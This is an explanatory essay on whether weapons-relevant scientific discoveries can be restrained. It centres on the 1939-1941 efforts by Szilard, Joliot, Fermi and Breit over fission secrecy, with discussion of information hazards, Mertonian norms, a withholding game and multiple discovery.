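# Can Scientific Discoveries with Weapons Potential Be Restrained?

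## What does it mean to restrain a discovery?

Some scientific discoveries can be used to make weapons. The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 led to both nuclear power stations and the atomic bomb, and research on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine maker or an attacker. Restraint is a decision not to investigate, publish, build or deploy something because of the harm it could do to others. Individual scientists, whole fields, journals, companies and governments have all tried it. People often object that restraint is pointless when several groups are working on the same problem, because another group will succeed anyway. The general form of this objection is the inevitability claim, which holds that a discovery or technology will come about whatever any one person, group or state decides.

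Whether a technology was restrained depends partly on motive, because many technologies arrived late, or never, for reasons unrelated to harm. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), lists many examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These cases are some evidence that a useful technology can stay unbuilt for a long time, but they don't show anyone restraining one. Maas uses the word more broadly, for any decision to hold off indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He finds real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure behind only a few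 of his cases.

Most of the disputed discoveries come from dual-use research, whose results can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Taken literally, the term covers almost all research. In *Science for Peace and Socialism*, a tract from the late 1940s, Bernal and Cornforth (2025) complained that security officers, given their way, could find a military reason to classify practically any piece of science. They borrowed an example from the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt, that the size of the earth ought to be secret because people need it to aim long-range rockets. Physiology and medicine would have to be secret too, since any part of them might help someone design a chemical or bacteriological weapon.

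"Could someone misuse this?" is a poor test, because the answer is nearly always yes. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) suggest more discriminating questions: whether people who would misuse the result know about it and care, what skills and resources they would need, and whether the return would be high enough for them to keep using it. The answers might all be reasons to hide a working blueprint for a bomb, but none would be a reason to hide the size of the earth.

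### Where restraint can act

A discovery passes through several hands on its way to becoming a weapon, and different people can stop it at different places.

| Point of restraint | Who can act | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigating | A scientist; a field, by agreement; a company or state that refuses money or permission | No result, unless somebody else does the work |
| Not publishing | A scientist; a field, by agreement; a journal; a company; a state, through secrecy law | A result that few people know |
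| Not building | A company; a state | Knowledge, perhaps public, and no device |
| Not deploying | A company; a state | A device that its owner could still decide to use |

Individuals have full control over the top row, but only for their own work. A field can do more if its members agree on a moratorium, a stop to a line of research for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Whittlestone and Ovadya also raise the possibility of assessing risk before a project starts, much as institutional review boards screen biomedical proposals for danger to human subjects. They acknowledge that this is difficult because much AI research aims at very general capabilities, and nobody can list all their later uses at the proposal stage.

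More actors can restrain a discovery at publication than at any other point. The physicist Leo Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940, and later that year American journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. States can go further and make disclosure a crime. Companies decide for themselves what to release. In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, for fear of malicious use.

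Withholding means keeping all or part of a finished result from publication or general release, and it comes in degrees. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish between what someone releases, when they release it, and who receives it. A laboratory might publish its findings without its computer code, publish everything a year late, or send the full paper to twenty colleagues and a summary to everyone else. Someone who objects to one of these may accept another.

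The individual scientist does not appear further down the table, because building things usually takes an organisation with money. Edward Teller had plans for a nuclear weapon with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The line between building and deploying is clear enough for a bomb in a bunker but much less clear for software, because publishing the finished product can also deploy it, by giving a working copy to anyone who wants one. Restraint can also come after first use. According to Maas, treaties led to the end of the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era.

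Early restraint is harder to undo than late restraint, but people have to choose it knowing less about the harm. If a scientist never does an experiment, there is no result for anyone to steal or reconsider using, but the scientist has to decide by guessing at the harm. A government that has stockpiled a finished weapon knows very well what it is declining to use, but it can quickly reverse that decision.

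### What there is to keep secret

It is misleading to talk about "the secret" of a weapon as though it were a single object that somebody either has or lacks. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a naval laboratory discovers a paint that hides ships from radar. The navy might keep four things from a rival. The first is the proof of possibility, the knowledge that something can be done but not how to do it. The second is the principle, which here is that thin layers of two substances absorb radio waves. The third is the detailed results, meaning the recipe, the thickness of each layer, and the test figures. The fourth is whatever a shipyard needs to use the recipe. That includes a mineral from one particular mine and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and from other people that written documents do not fully convey. For example, the yard's best painters can tell by touch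 when a coat is ready for the next one, but they could not write down how they do it.

Now the navy sails a painted ship past the rival's coast. Lookouts can see the ship, but it doesn't appear on radar. The rival now knows that a ship can be hidden from radar, even though the navy has published nothing and the recipe is still in the safe. The rival's engineers, who had spent years failing to get money for this work, now get it. They guess the principle fairly soon, since few ideas would explain what the radar operators missed. Then a spy brings them the recipe, but the paint on their first ship peels because they had to use a poorer mineral and nobody there has learned to apply the coats. The navy has failed to keep the possibility, the principle or the details secret, but its rival still can't hide a ship.

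The example also shows that withholding a paper cannot protect a secret that using the weapon reveals. In the famous case of the atomic bomb, the biggest secret was that such a bomb was possible, and the destruction of Hiroshima gave it away, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. Only days later, the US government published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report. It covered the physics of chain reactions and a good deal about making the explosive material, but only the barest facts about how the weapon fitted together. Officials reasoned that everything in the report was already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was of no great use to a country that wanted a bomb. They disclosed the principle of the bomb so that they could guard the details more firmly.

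Even "the principle" may consist of several discoveries. Weart finds no single discovery that showed how to build an atomic bomb. In March 1939, physicists published the finding that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In the spring of 1940, an American group found that carbon would serve as a moderator, the material that a reactor needs to slow those neutrons, but did not publish the result. The 1939 publication therefore revealed only part of the secret.

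After the war Americans disagreed about what to guard. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a government study of 1946, favoured controlling uranium ore and letting the knowledge become general, because thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide than a drawing. Winston Churchill wanted to protect the practical method of production, which the Americans had developed at enormous expense. Congress chose to restrict the knowledge itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered practically all data about making atomic weapons or their explosive material, whoever produced it and wherever, and such knowledge was later described as "born secret". Shapin connects the dispute to a distinction the philosopher Gilbert Ryle was drawing in the same years between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. If know-how is what matters, a law about documents guards the wrong thing. Bernal and Cornforth,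 who had no interest in supporting censorship, had seen the same difficulty in industry, where wartime experience showed that people could not simply take knowledge out of a report and apply it. How much this slows down a capable weapons programme is a disputed empirical question.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls it a data hazard when the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an idea hazard when a general idea is enough because a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. Proof of possibility is similar to an idea hazard, since demonstrating that a bomb works makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it and succeed.

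Bostrom adds a case that the paint example leaves out. Someone who wants to do damage has a huge number of possible methods, most of them bad, and the hard part may be choosing one. Drawing attention to a promising method can therefore raise the risk even if every fact about it is already in the library. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and a clumsy attempt at concealment can create one. *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, was by Bostrom's account rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. His paper catalogues the harms that information can do, but he says he has not tried to measure how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. The paper therefore cannot settle whether any particular result should stay unpublished.

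### Why scientists object to secrecy

Withholding a discovery goes against a norm that scientists learn early. In the classic account, *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described the moral rules that scientists hold themselves to. He called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Merton reasoned that every finding rests on the work of earlier and contemporary scientists, so it belongs to the community. The discoverer has no right to control its use and can claim only recognition. Because recognition comes with publication, a scientist who keeps a result back breaks a duty to colleagues and gives up the only reward available, which may well go to a rival who publishes first.

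Merton observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when the person suppressing it has nothing to gain. His example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Even admirers of Cavendish's genius felt there was something selfish in this. Merton's essay makes no exception for dangerous results. In a later footnote, he remarked that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work, but he did not add an exception to the passage on secrecy.

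Different rules apply to inventors. Merton quotes an American court decision of 1897 on the rights of an inventor: "He may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." A company has a property right to keep its research to itself, while a university physicist who does the same lets colleagues down. This difference matters when research moves from universities into firms.

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, objected to secrecy in similar terms. Merton cites his 1939 book *The Social Function of Science* for the view that modern science developed alongside a definite rejection of secrecy as an ideal. By the late 1940s Bernal also had a more practical complaint. He and Cornforth wrote that military secrecy spreads because scientists who are afraid of giving something away by accident stop talking freely even about work that is not secret. They thought industrial secrecy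 was just as harmful and even more futile, since many rival firms knew most of the supposed secrets and paid for the same research several times over.

Their tract is a polemic for socialist planning, but the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, offers less partisan evidence about secrecy. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, argued that technical progress depended on scientists talking across their specialities, and got his way. He then held regular colloquia at Los Alamos where the heads of the research divisions shared their problems. Since even the people building the most secret weapon of the war needed open discussion among themselves, Bernal's claim that secrecy slows research looks sound.

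In practice, scientists often depart from the norm of openness. Embassy of Good Science's *Mertonian norms* lists secrecy among the "counter-norms" that describe how research often works, with results kept behind paywalls or never published. Scientists have also long kept quiet about unfinished work so that nobody beats them to the next result. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that even in AI, a field with a strong public commitment to openness, few laboratories always release everything that another group would need to run or easily replicate their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. Withholding a result because it is dangerous also departs from the norm, but for a more serious reason than these.

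### Three questions in one

People who argue about whether a discovery can be restrained are often answering different questions.

One question is whether anyone can keep the result from others at all. That depends on how many groups are close to it and which of the four kinds of knowledge they still lack.

Another question is how long the restraint will last. A useful measure is lead time, the time between when one group reaches a result and when its rivals do. Four years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. More effort does not necessarily lengthen the lead. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and that a country may be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. If so, a leading country that hurries to the next generation gains no extra lead and only brings both sides sooner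 to more destructive weapons. Bostrom gives no data for this possibility, but it means the leading country can sometimes have a selfish reason to go slowly.

Another question is whether the time gained is worth the drawbacks of secrecy. The American classification system cost almost $17 billion in 2016, according to Shapin, and secrecy also hinders scientific progress. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that it can concentrate power in the few wealthy groups that hold the knowledge.

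Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recalls that the Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists were just as able to discover the truths of nature. They argued that secrecy might slow another nuclear power slightly, but would harm American science too much to be worth the delay.

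Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a widely used program have to assume that somebody else will find it too, perhaps within weeks. They still usually tell the maker privately and publish later, because a few weeks are enough to repair the program.

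## What happened when physicists tried to keep fission secret?

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, which is called fission, and release a large amount of energy. The splitting nucleus also emits two or three neutrons, and if on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. In a reactor the chain reaction is held steady, while in a bomb it grows until the uranium blows apart. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting the rare isotope uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The two serious candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen.

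At the start of 1939 nobody had measured how many neutrons fission releases. A chain reaction is possible only if fission releases neutrons, so this number was the first thing physicists tried to keep secret.

### A plan made before the discovery

Leo Szilard had wanted a secrecy agreement since 1935, more than three years before anyone knew of fission. As a refugee in England, he had realised that a chain reaction would be possible in any element that gave off two particles when one struck it, though he did not know which element might. He patented the idea and, because patents are normally public, persuaded the British government to keep this one secret, warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. According to Weart, a patent was the only way a scientist could then control what others did with his work.

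Szilard also proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists show results in the dangerous area only to people working on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found scientific secrecy alien.

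They were right about the physics, since none of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would have worked. He later came to agree. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing one promising element after another and then giving up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission, and on 26 January 1939 he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal. An agreement in 1935 would have asked physicists to give up open publication because of a danger that Szilard, who had done the most to warn of it, stopped believing in shortly before it became real.

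### The attempt of spring 1939

By then Szilard was in New York, without a job. The leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University was Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that they ought to keep quiet about any neutrons from fission. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard later thought that they had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

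On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. The letter, which survives in the Joliot and Szilard correspondence, was a surprisingly weak appeal. Szilard explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but he didn't ask Joliot to withhold anything. He wrote that he was only preparing Joliot for a cable he might send later, and that he hoped the precaution would prove unnecessary. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days afterwards and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. Joliot did not reply to Szilard. No cable came, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

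Meanwhile, both groups looked for the neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected them at Columbia in a single afternoon. Fermi's team found them with a different apparatus. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia.

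A few days later Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee like Szilard, met in Washington to decide whether the journal should print the papers. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi favored it, but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, so they agreed to ask for an indefinite delay.

The agreement collapsed almost at once, because the three men learned that Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not yet published the number of neutrons released, on which the chain reaction depended. He also thought the Americans could put pressure on Joliot by staying silent, since they would see his results but he would not see theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

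Szilard's friends did not wait for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a full plan for delaying publication. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what and when. The journals would not print the papers until it was certain that doing so would cause no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

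Support came quickly. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was more doubtful. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes him as insisting that physics should not use secrecy, and quotes Teller's memory that Bohr thought nobody would ever produce nuclear energy. According to Weart, Bohr still agreed to go along and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. Only the French still had to be persuaded.

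### Why Joliot published

The French cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press about the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. This was a misunderstanding, since the Carnegie physicists had seen only the few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which are too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. A second release, on 16 March, made matters worse by saying that the French discovery merely confirmed the Carnegie result. To the French, it must have looked as though the Americans were giving the secret to newspapers and taking the credit while asking everyone else to keep quiet.

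Szilard cabled an explanation and asked again. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish now. Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print.

Pegram had also been misinformed. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist at the University of Illinois, about the Columbia results and sworn him to secrecy. When Rabi visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew, he took this as proof that the news was already out, although the restricted circulation Szilard wanted was working in this case.

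The sources disagree about why Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history from 1945, attributes his refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he had been among the first to understand the case for delay, but that other groups were working on the problem and journals and newspapers were already explaining its consequences for energy. He said these were his only reasons. He supported an agreement in principle, but said it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question.

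Weart found more reasons in the later recollections of Joliot's colleagues. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The French hoped to build industrial reactors and feared they would struggle to raise money if someone else published first. They also doubted that private copies could be kept out of Germany and the Soviet Union, and they thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. These recollections were recorded decades later and may be wrong, but Joliot was also unlikely to mention funding when writing politely to a colleague he had just refused. The fullest explanation probably combines what he wrote then with what his colleagues remembered.

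Joliot's decision is easier to understand as a simple game in which two laboratories must each withhold or publish without knowing what the other will do. The table shows Joliot's payoffs, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | Other side withholds | Other side publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Joliot withholds | 3 | 0 |
| Joliot publishes | 2 | 1 |

The best result, worth 3, is for both to keep quiet. The worst, worth 0, is to keep quiet while a rival takes the credit and the secret gets out anyway. If *p* is the probability that the other side withholds, Joliot can expect 3*p* from withholding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from publishing. Withholding is better only when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. Two people who both prefer secrecy can therefore still both publish because neither trusts the other enough to withhold.

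Joliot had little reason to think that *p* was so high, because the scheme had no precedent. As far as he knew, its backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi had written to him without mentioning it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Trust is even harder when more laboratories are involved. If five other laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all five would do so was only 33%. This difficulty was behind Joliot's demand that an agreement include everyone.

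Szilard's scheme included sensible ways of improving these odds. If anyone who publishes loses access to the private manuscripts, the payoff for publishing against a withholder might fall from 2 to 1. Publishing would then be worth 1 whatever the other side does, and withholding would be better once *p* is above one third. Recording the date of each unpublished paper also helps, because a scientist who withholds while a rival publishes can still prove who was first.

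But the model assumes that Joliot valued joint secrecy more than anything else. If he thought a bomb was a distant fantasy, he would have seen no benefit in secrecy, only lost time and credit. If joint withholding is worth 1.5 to him instead of 3, publishing is his better choice whatever the other side does, and no promise from New York could have changed his mind. His letter suggests the problem was trust. His colleagues' memories suggest he also didn't take the danger seriously enough, in which case Szilard needed to convince him about the physics before asking him to agree to secrecy.

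### What the French papers set off

The French sent their next paper to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April. In it they estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look only just possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French paper made a chain reaction seem easier than it was.

Governments heard about it within days. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the German response to this paper. Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk at Göttingen on a "uranium burner", and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April. The participants decided to collect all the uranium in Germany, and Abraham Esau, who led the conference, banned the export of uranium compounds. Independently, two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm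 Groth, wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By the time war broke out, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted to fission.

In Britain the physicist George Thomson reacted to the same paper, and by 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium. The evidence for the Soviet Union is thinner, and Weart says only that the French work may have prompted the letters that Igor Kurchatov and others sent to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about that time.

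Weart calls the failure of Szilard's campaign disastrous. The dates leave little doubt that the French paper prompted these particular approaches to government, but silence in Paris and New York might have gained only months. Newspapers had been reporting on fission since January, and on 11 February the *Science News Letter* discussed it in connection with explosives. In June Siegfried Flügge, who worked at the Berlin institute where Otto Hahn had discovered fission, published a review explaining that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. Germany's early start did not give it a bomb, or even a working reactor. The British programme that began in the same week later contributed to the Manhattan Project, so the side Szilard wanted to protect also gained from the publication.

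### Why 1940 was different

Szilard wrote to Joliot in July 1939 that he regretted the outcome, but that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. He suggested that physicists could perhaps still stop certain kinds of publication later and so establish "a sort of second line of defense". His forecast was good, since physicists had not yet made the measurements that would show how to build a reactor and what to do with one.

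The outbreak of war in September led scientists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing anything with possible military uses. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, went on publishing. Szilard asked the new government committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs, to do something about this. He had also noticed that his plan was hardest on young physicists who had not yet made their names, and suggested paying them extra in compensation. The committee did nothing. At its meeting in late April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

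By then Szilard had held back his own paper, which gave detailed calculations for a uranium and graphite reactor. Weart presents this as the one step entirely within his power. It was also a bargaining move. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that official delay frustrated him and that he told Albert Einstein he would publish unless the government asked him not to and took some action. Einstein put the threat into a letter that reached President Roosevelt. Szilard's exchange with Tate and Mitchell, the editor and the publications manager of the *Physical Review*, shows that the paper was on its way to print. The journal's office agreed in February to keep it from the printer until he released it, and in April Tate accepted it but asked him to shorten it. Szilard did not tell Tate until 23 May that Briggs had requested a delay.

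The next case was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A graphite reactor would work only if carbon absorbed very few, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it did. Szilard suggested not publishing the figure. Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard remembered it, and called the idea absurd. But this time Pegram sided with Szilard and asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and he did. Fermi later described the secrecy more calmly. Esposito (2008), in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy*, quotes him as saying that a group including Szilard and himself "agreed privately to delay further publications".

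In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on what happens to uranium-238, the common isotope, inside a reactor. Turner predicted that it would absorb neutrons and turn in stages into a new element that would undergo fission. That element was plutonium, the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic weapon without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not yet exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

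Two physicists in Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had not heard any of this. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed their observation of neptunium, the first step in the sequence that Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with the fission problem, so however conscientious they were, they did not know they had anything to hide. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

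The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had already begun to organise a remedy. Smyth says Breit proposed a censorship committee at a National Research Council meeting in April, while Weart dates his first move to around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee to watch over publication in every field of military interest, and Breit ran the part dealing with uranium. When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to five colleagues and then told the editor whether to print it. The arrangement was voluntary, and the physicists ran it without government participation. German troops were overrunning France as the plan took shape. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such thing six months earlier, but that the country was now practically at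 war.

The war had made secrecy more valuable and publishing less tempting. Breit also had fewer people to persuade than Szilard had. British and French physicists were already silent, so he needed only the Americans, and he could reach nearly all of them through a few journal editors. An author no longer had to guess what a rival would do, because the rival's paper had to pass the same committee. In the game's terms, this pushed *p* close to one, at least among Americans.

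Breit also promised credit. He expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This largely happened. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate sent forward in March 1946. Two of them reported the discovery of plutonium. The journal had received them in January and March 1941, and it published them in April 1946. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, still received credit and shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

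Secrecy worked less well for Turner's idea. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist working in Germany, finished a paper that described how a reactor could breed plutonium. According to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (2024), he relied entirely on published work, mainly a Soviet paper of 1940. He did not know whether fission released enough neutrons for breeding, and he was guessing from theory that plutonium would split. Still, he reached the same idea about fifteen months after Turner, without seeing Turner's paper.

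### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

The secret most likely to have mattered was Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. In January 1941 two German physicists, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, reported a value more than twice as high as his, which implied that a graphite reactor would not work. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

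Many accounts say the same. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in different countries, says that Bothe's error forced the Germans to depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, also blamed Bothe. He said in 1967 that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons.

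*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes that Bothe blundered. It finds that both Bothe and Fermi used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so both results need correcting. It also concludes that Bothe was right about the material he had, because German graphite was impractical for a reactor. Traces of impurities such as boron are enough to ruin graphite as a moderator.

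That weakens the story of a mistake, but it doesn't by itself show that the secret was worthless. Bothe needed to know whether the trouble lay in carbon or in the impurities. With Fermi's figure, he would have known that carbon was fine and so that purer graphite was worth having. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped from France to Britain, also overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs, but British physicists were eventually able to check their value against Fermi's, while Bothe had nothing to check his against.

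Some historians challenge Weart's suggestion, arguing that German army officials knew purer graphite would work but chose heavy water because they expected it to be cheaper. If so, the officials would have learned nothing they needed from Fermi's paper, although a published success might still have persuaded them to pay for the graphite. Whether withholding the paper made a difference depends on what they understood in 1941 and whether they would have spent more if they had known that the Americans were relying on graphite.

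The carbon secret probably helped to keep Germany away from graphite, but nobody can show that it was decisive. Even if the figure had been published, the Germans would still have had to make tons of very pure graphite and then build a reactor in wartime. But secrecy had little downside for the Americans, so even a modest chance of misdirecting Germany was a good reason for it. Unfortunately, it also kept the number from friendly scientists. British and Soviet physicists both at first regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

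### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, obtained some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and had made all their research secret, and he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research and start on a bomb. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that the Western project existed. Because the intelligence supported what Flerov had inferred, it is hard to say how much his letter achieved by itself.

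The gap was easy to see. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and gave the reason. It also reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

Soviet scientists had already been saying for some time that a bomb might be possible. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military work on uranium in February of that year, drawing mainly on papers published abroad. Flerov learned from the missing articles that other countries took the possibility seriously enough to hide their work on it, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. American physicists had responded to news from Germany in much the same way. By April 1940 the Briggs committee had heard that a large part of a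 Berlin institute was working on uranium, and Szilard's draft of a new appeal to Joliot that month cited reports that Germany was preventing publication on the subject.

Readers are much less likely to notice one missing measurement than the disappearance of a whole field. Nobody in Germany could tell from the journals that Fermi had measured carbon's neutron absorption and withheld the result. Breit's committee did let harmless fission papers through, which might have helped hide the censorship, but Smyth says that the flow of papers to the committee soon fell almost to nothing because most American physicists had gone into war work. Flerov might have found the journals nearly as empty even without censorship.

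## If one researcher holds back, will another make the discovery anyway?

Turner and Houtermans independently worked out how a reactor could breed plutonium. Sociologists call this a multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz also invented calculus independently, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. If most discoveries happen this way, the main effect of holding one back is that another scientist gets the credit.

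In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published an article called "Are inventions inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes the hypothesis, suggested by such cases, that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Merton added that Macaulay, Engels, Einstein and many others had each arrived at this hypothesis independently.

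Merton had made a bolder claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. On this view, a discovery has a single author only because publication stopped everyone else from finishing. One of his arguments, in the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, was that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about being first if nobody else were close. That worry is reasonable evidence about what scientists believe, but the theory is very hard to test because discoveries by one person and discoveries by several can both be made to fit it.

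Unpublished discoveries are a better test, because other researchers can't learn of them and stop looking for the same thing. Merton pointed out that other people later repeated many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish left unpublished in his papers. For example, Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current, now called Ohm's law, in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it forty-six years later, in 1827.

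### Eventually, soon, or in use

"Someone else would have found it anyway" can mean three things. The first is that someone will find it eventually, which Cavendish's case supports. The second is that someone will find it soon. This is the claim that matters to a person who hopes to delay the discovery, and the forty-six years in Cavendish's case are evidence against it. The third is that someone will turn the discovery into a working technology, which takes money and a reason to do it. Telmo Pievani's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes how the French chemist Edouard Benedictus dropped a flask in the early 1900s and saw that it did not shatter, because a film of dried collodion on the inside held the pieces together. Benedictus had invented shatterproof glass, but he left it in a cupboard until the car market created a use for it.

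Lists of multiple discoveries, such as Ogburn and Thomas's, show that a second discoverer sometimes turns up quickly. But they include only the cases in which one did, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

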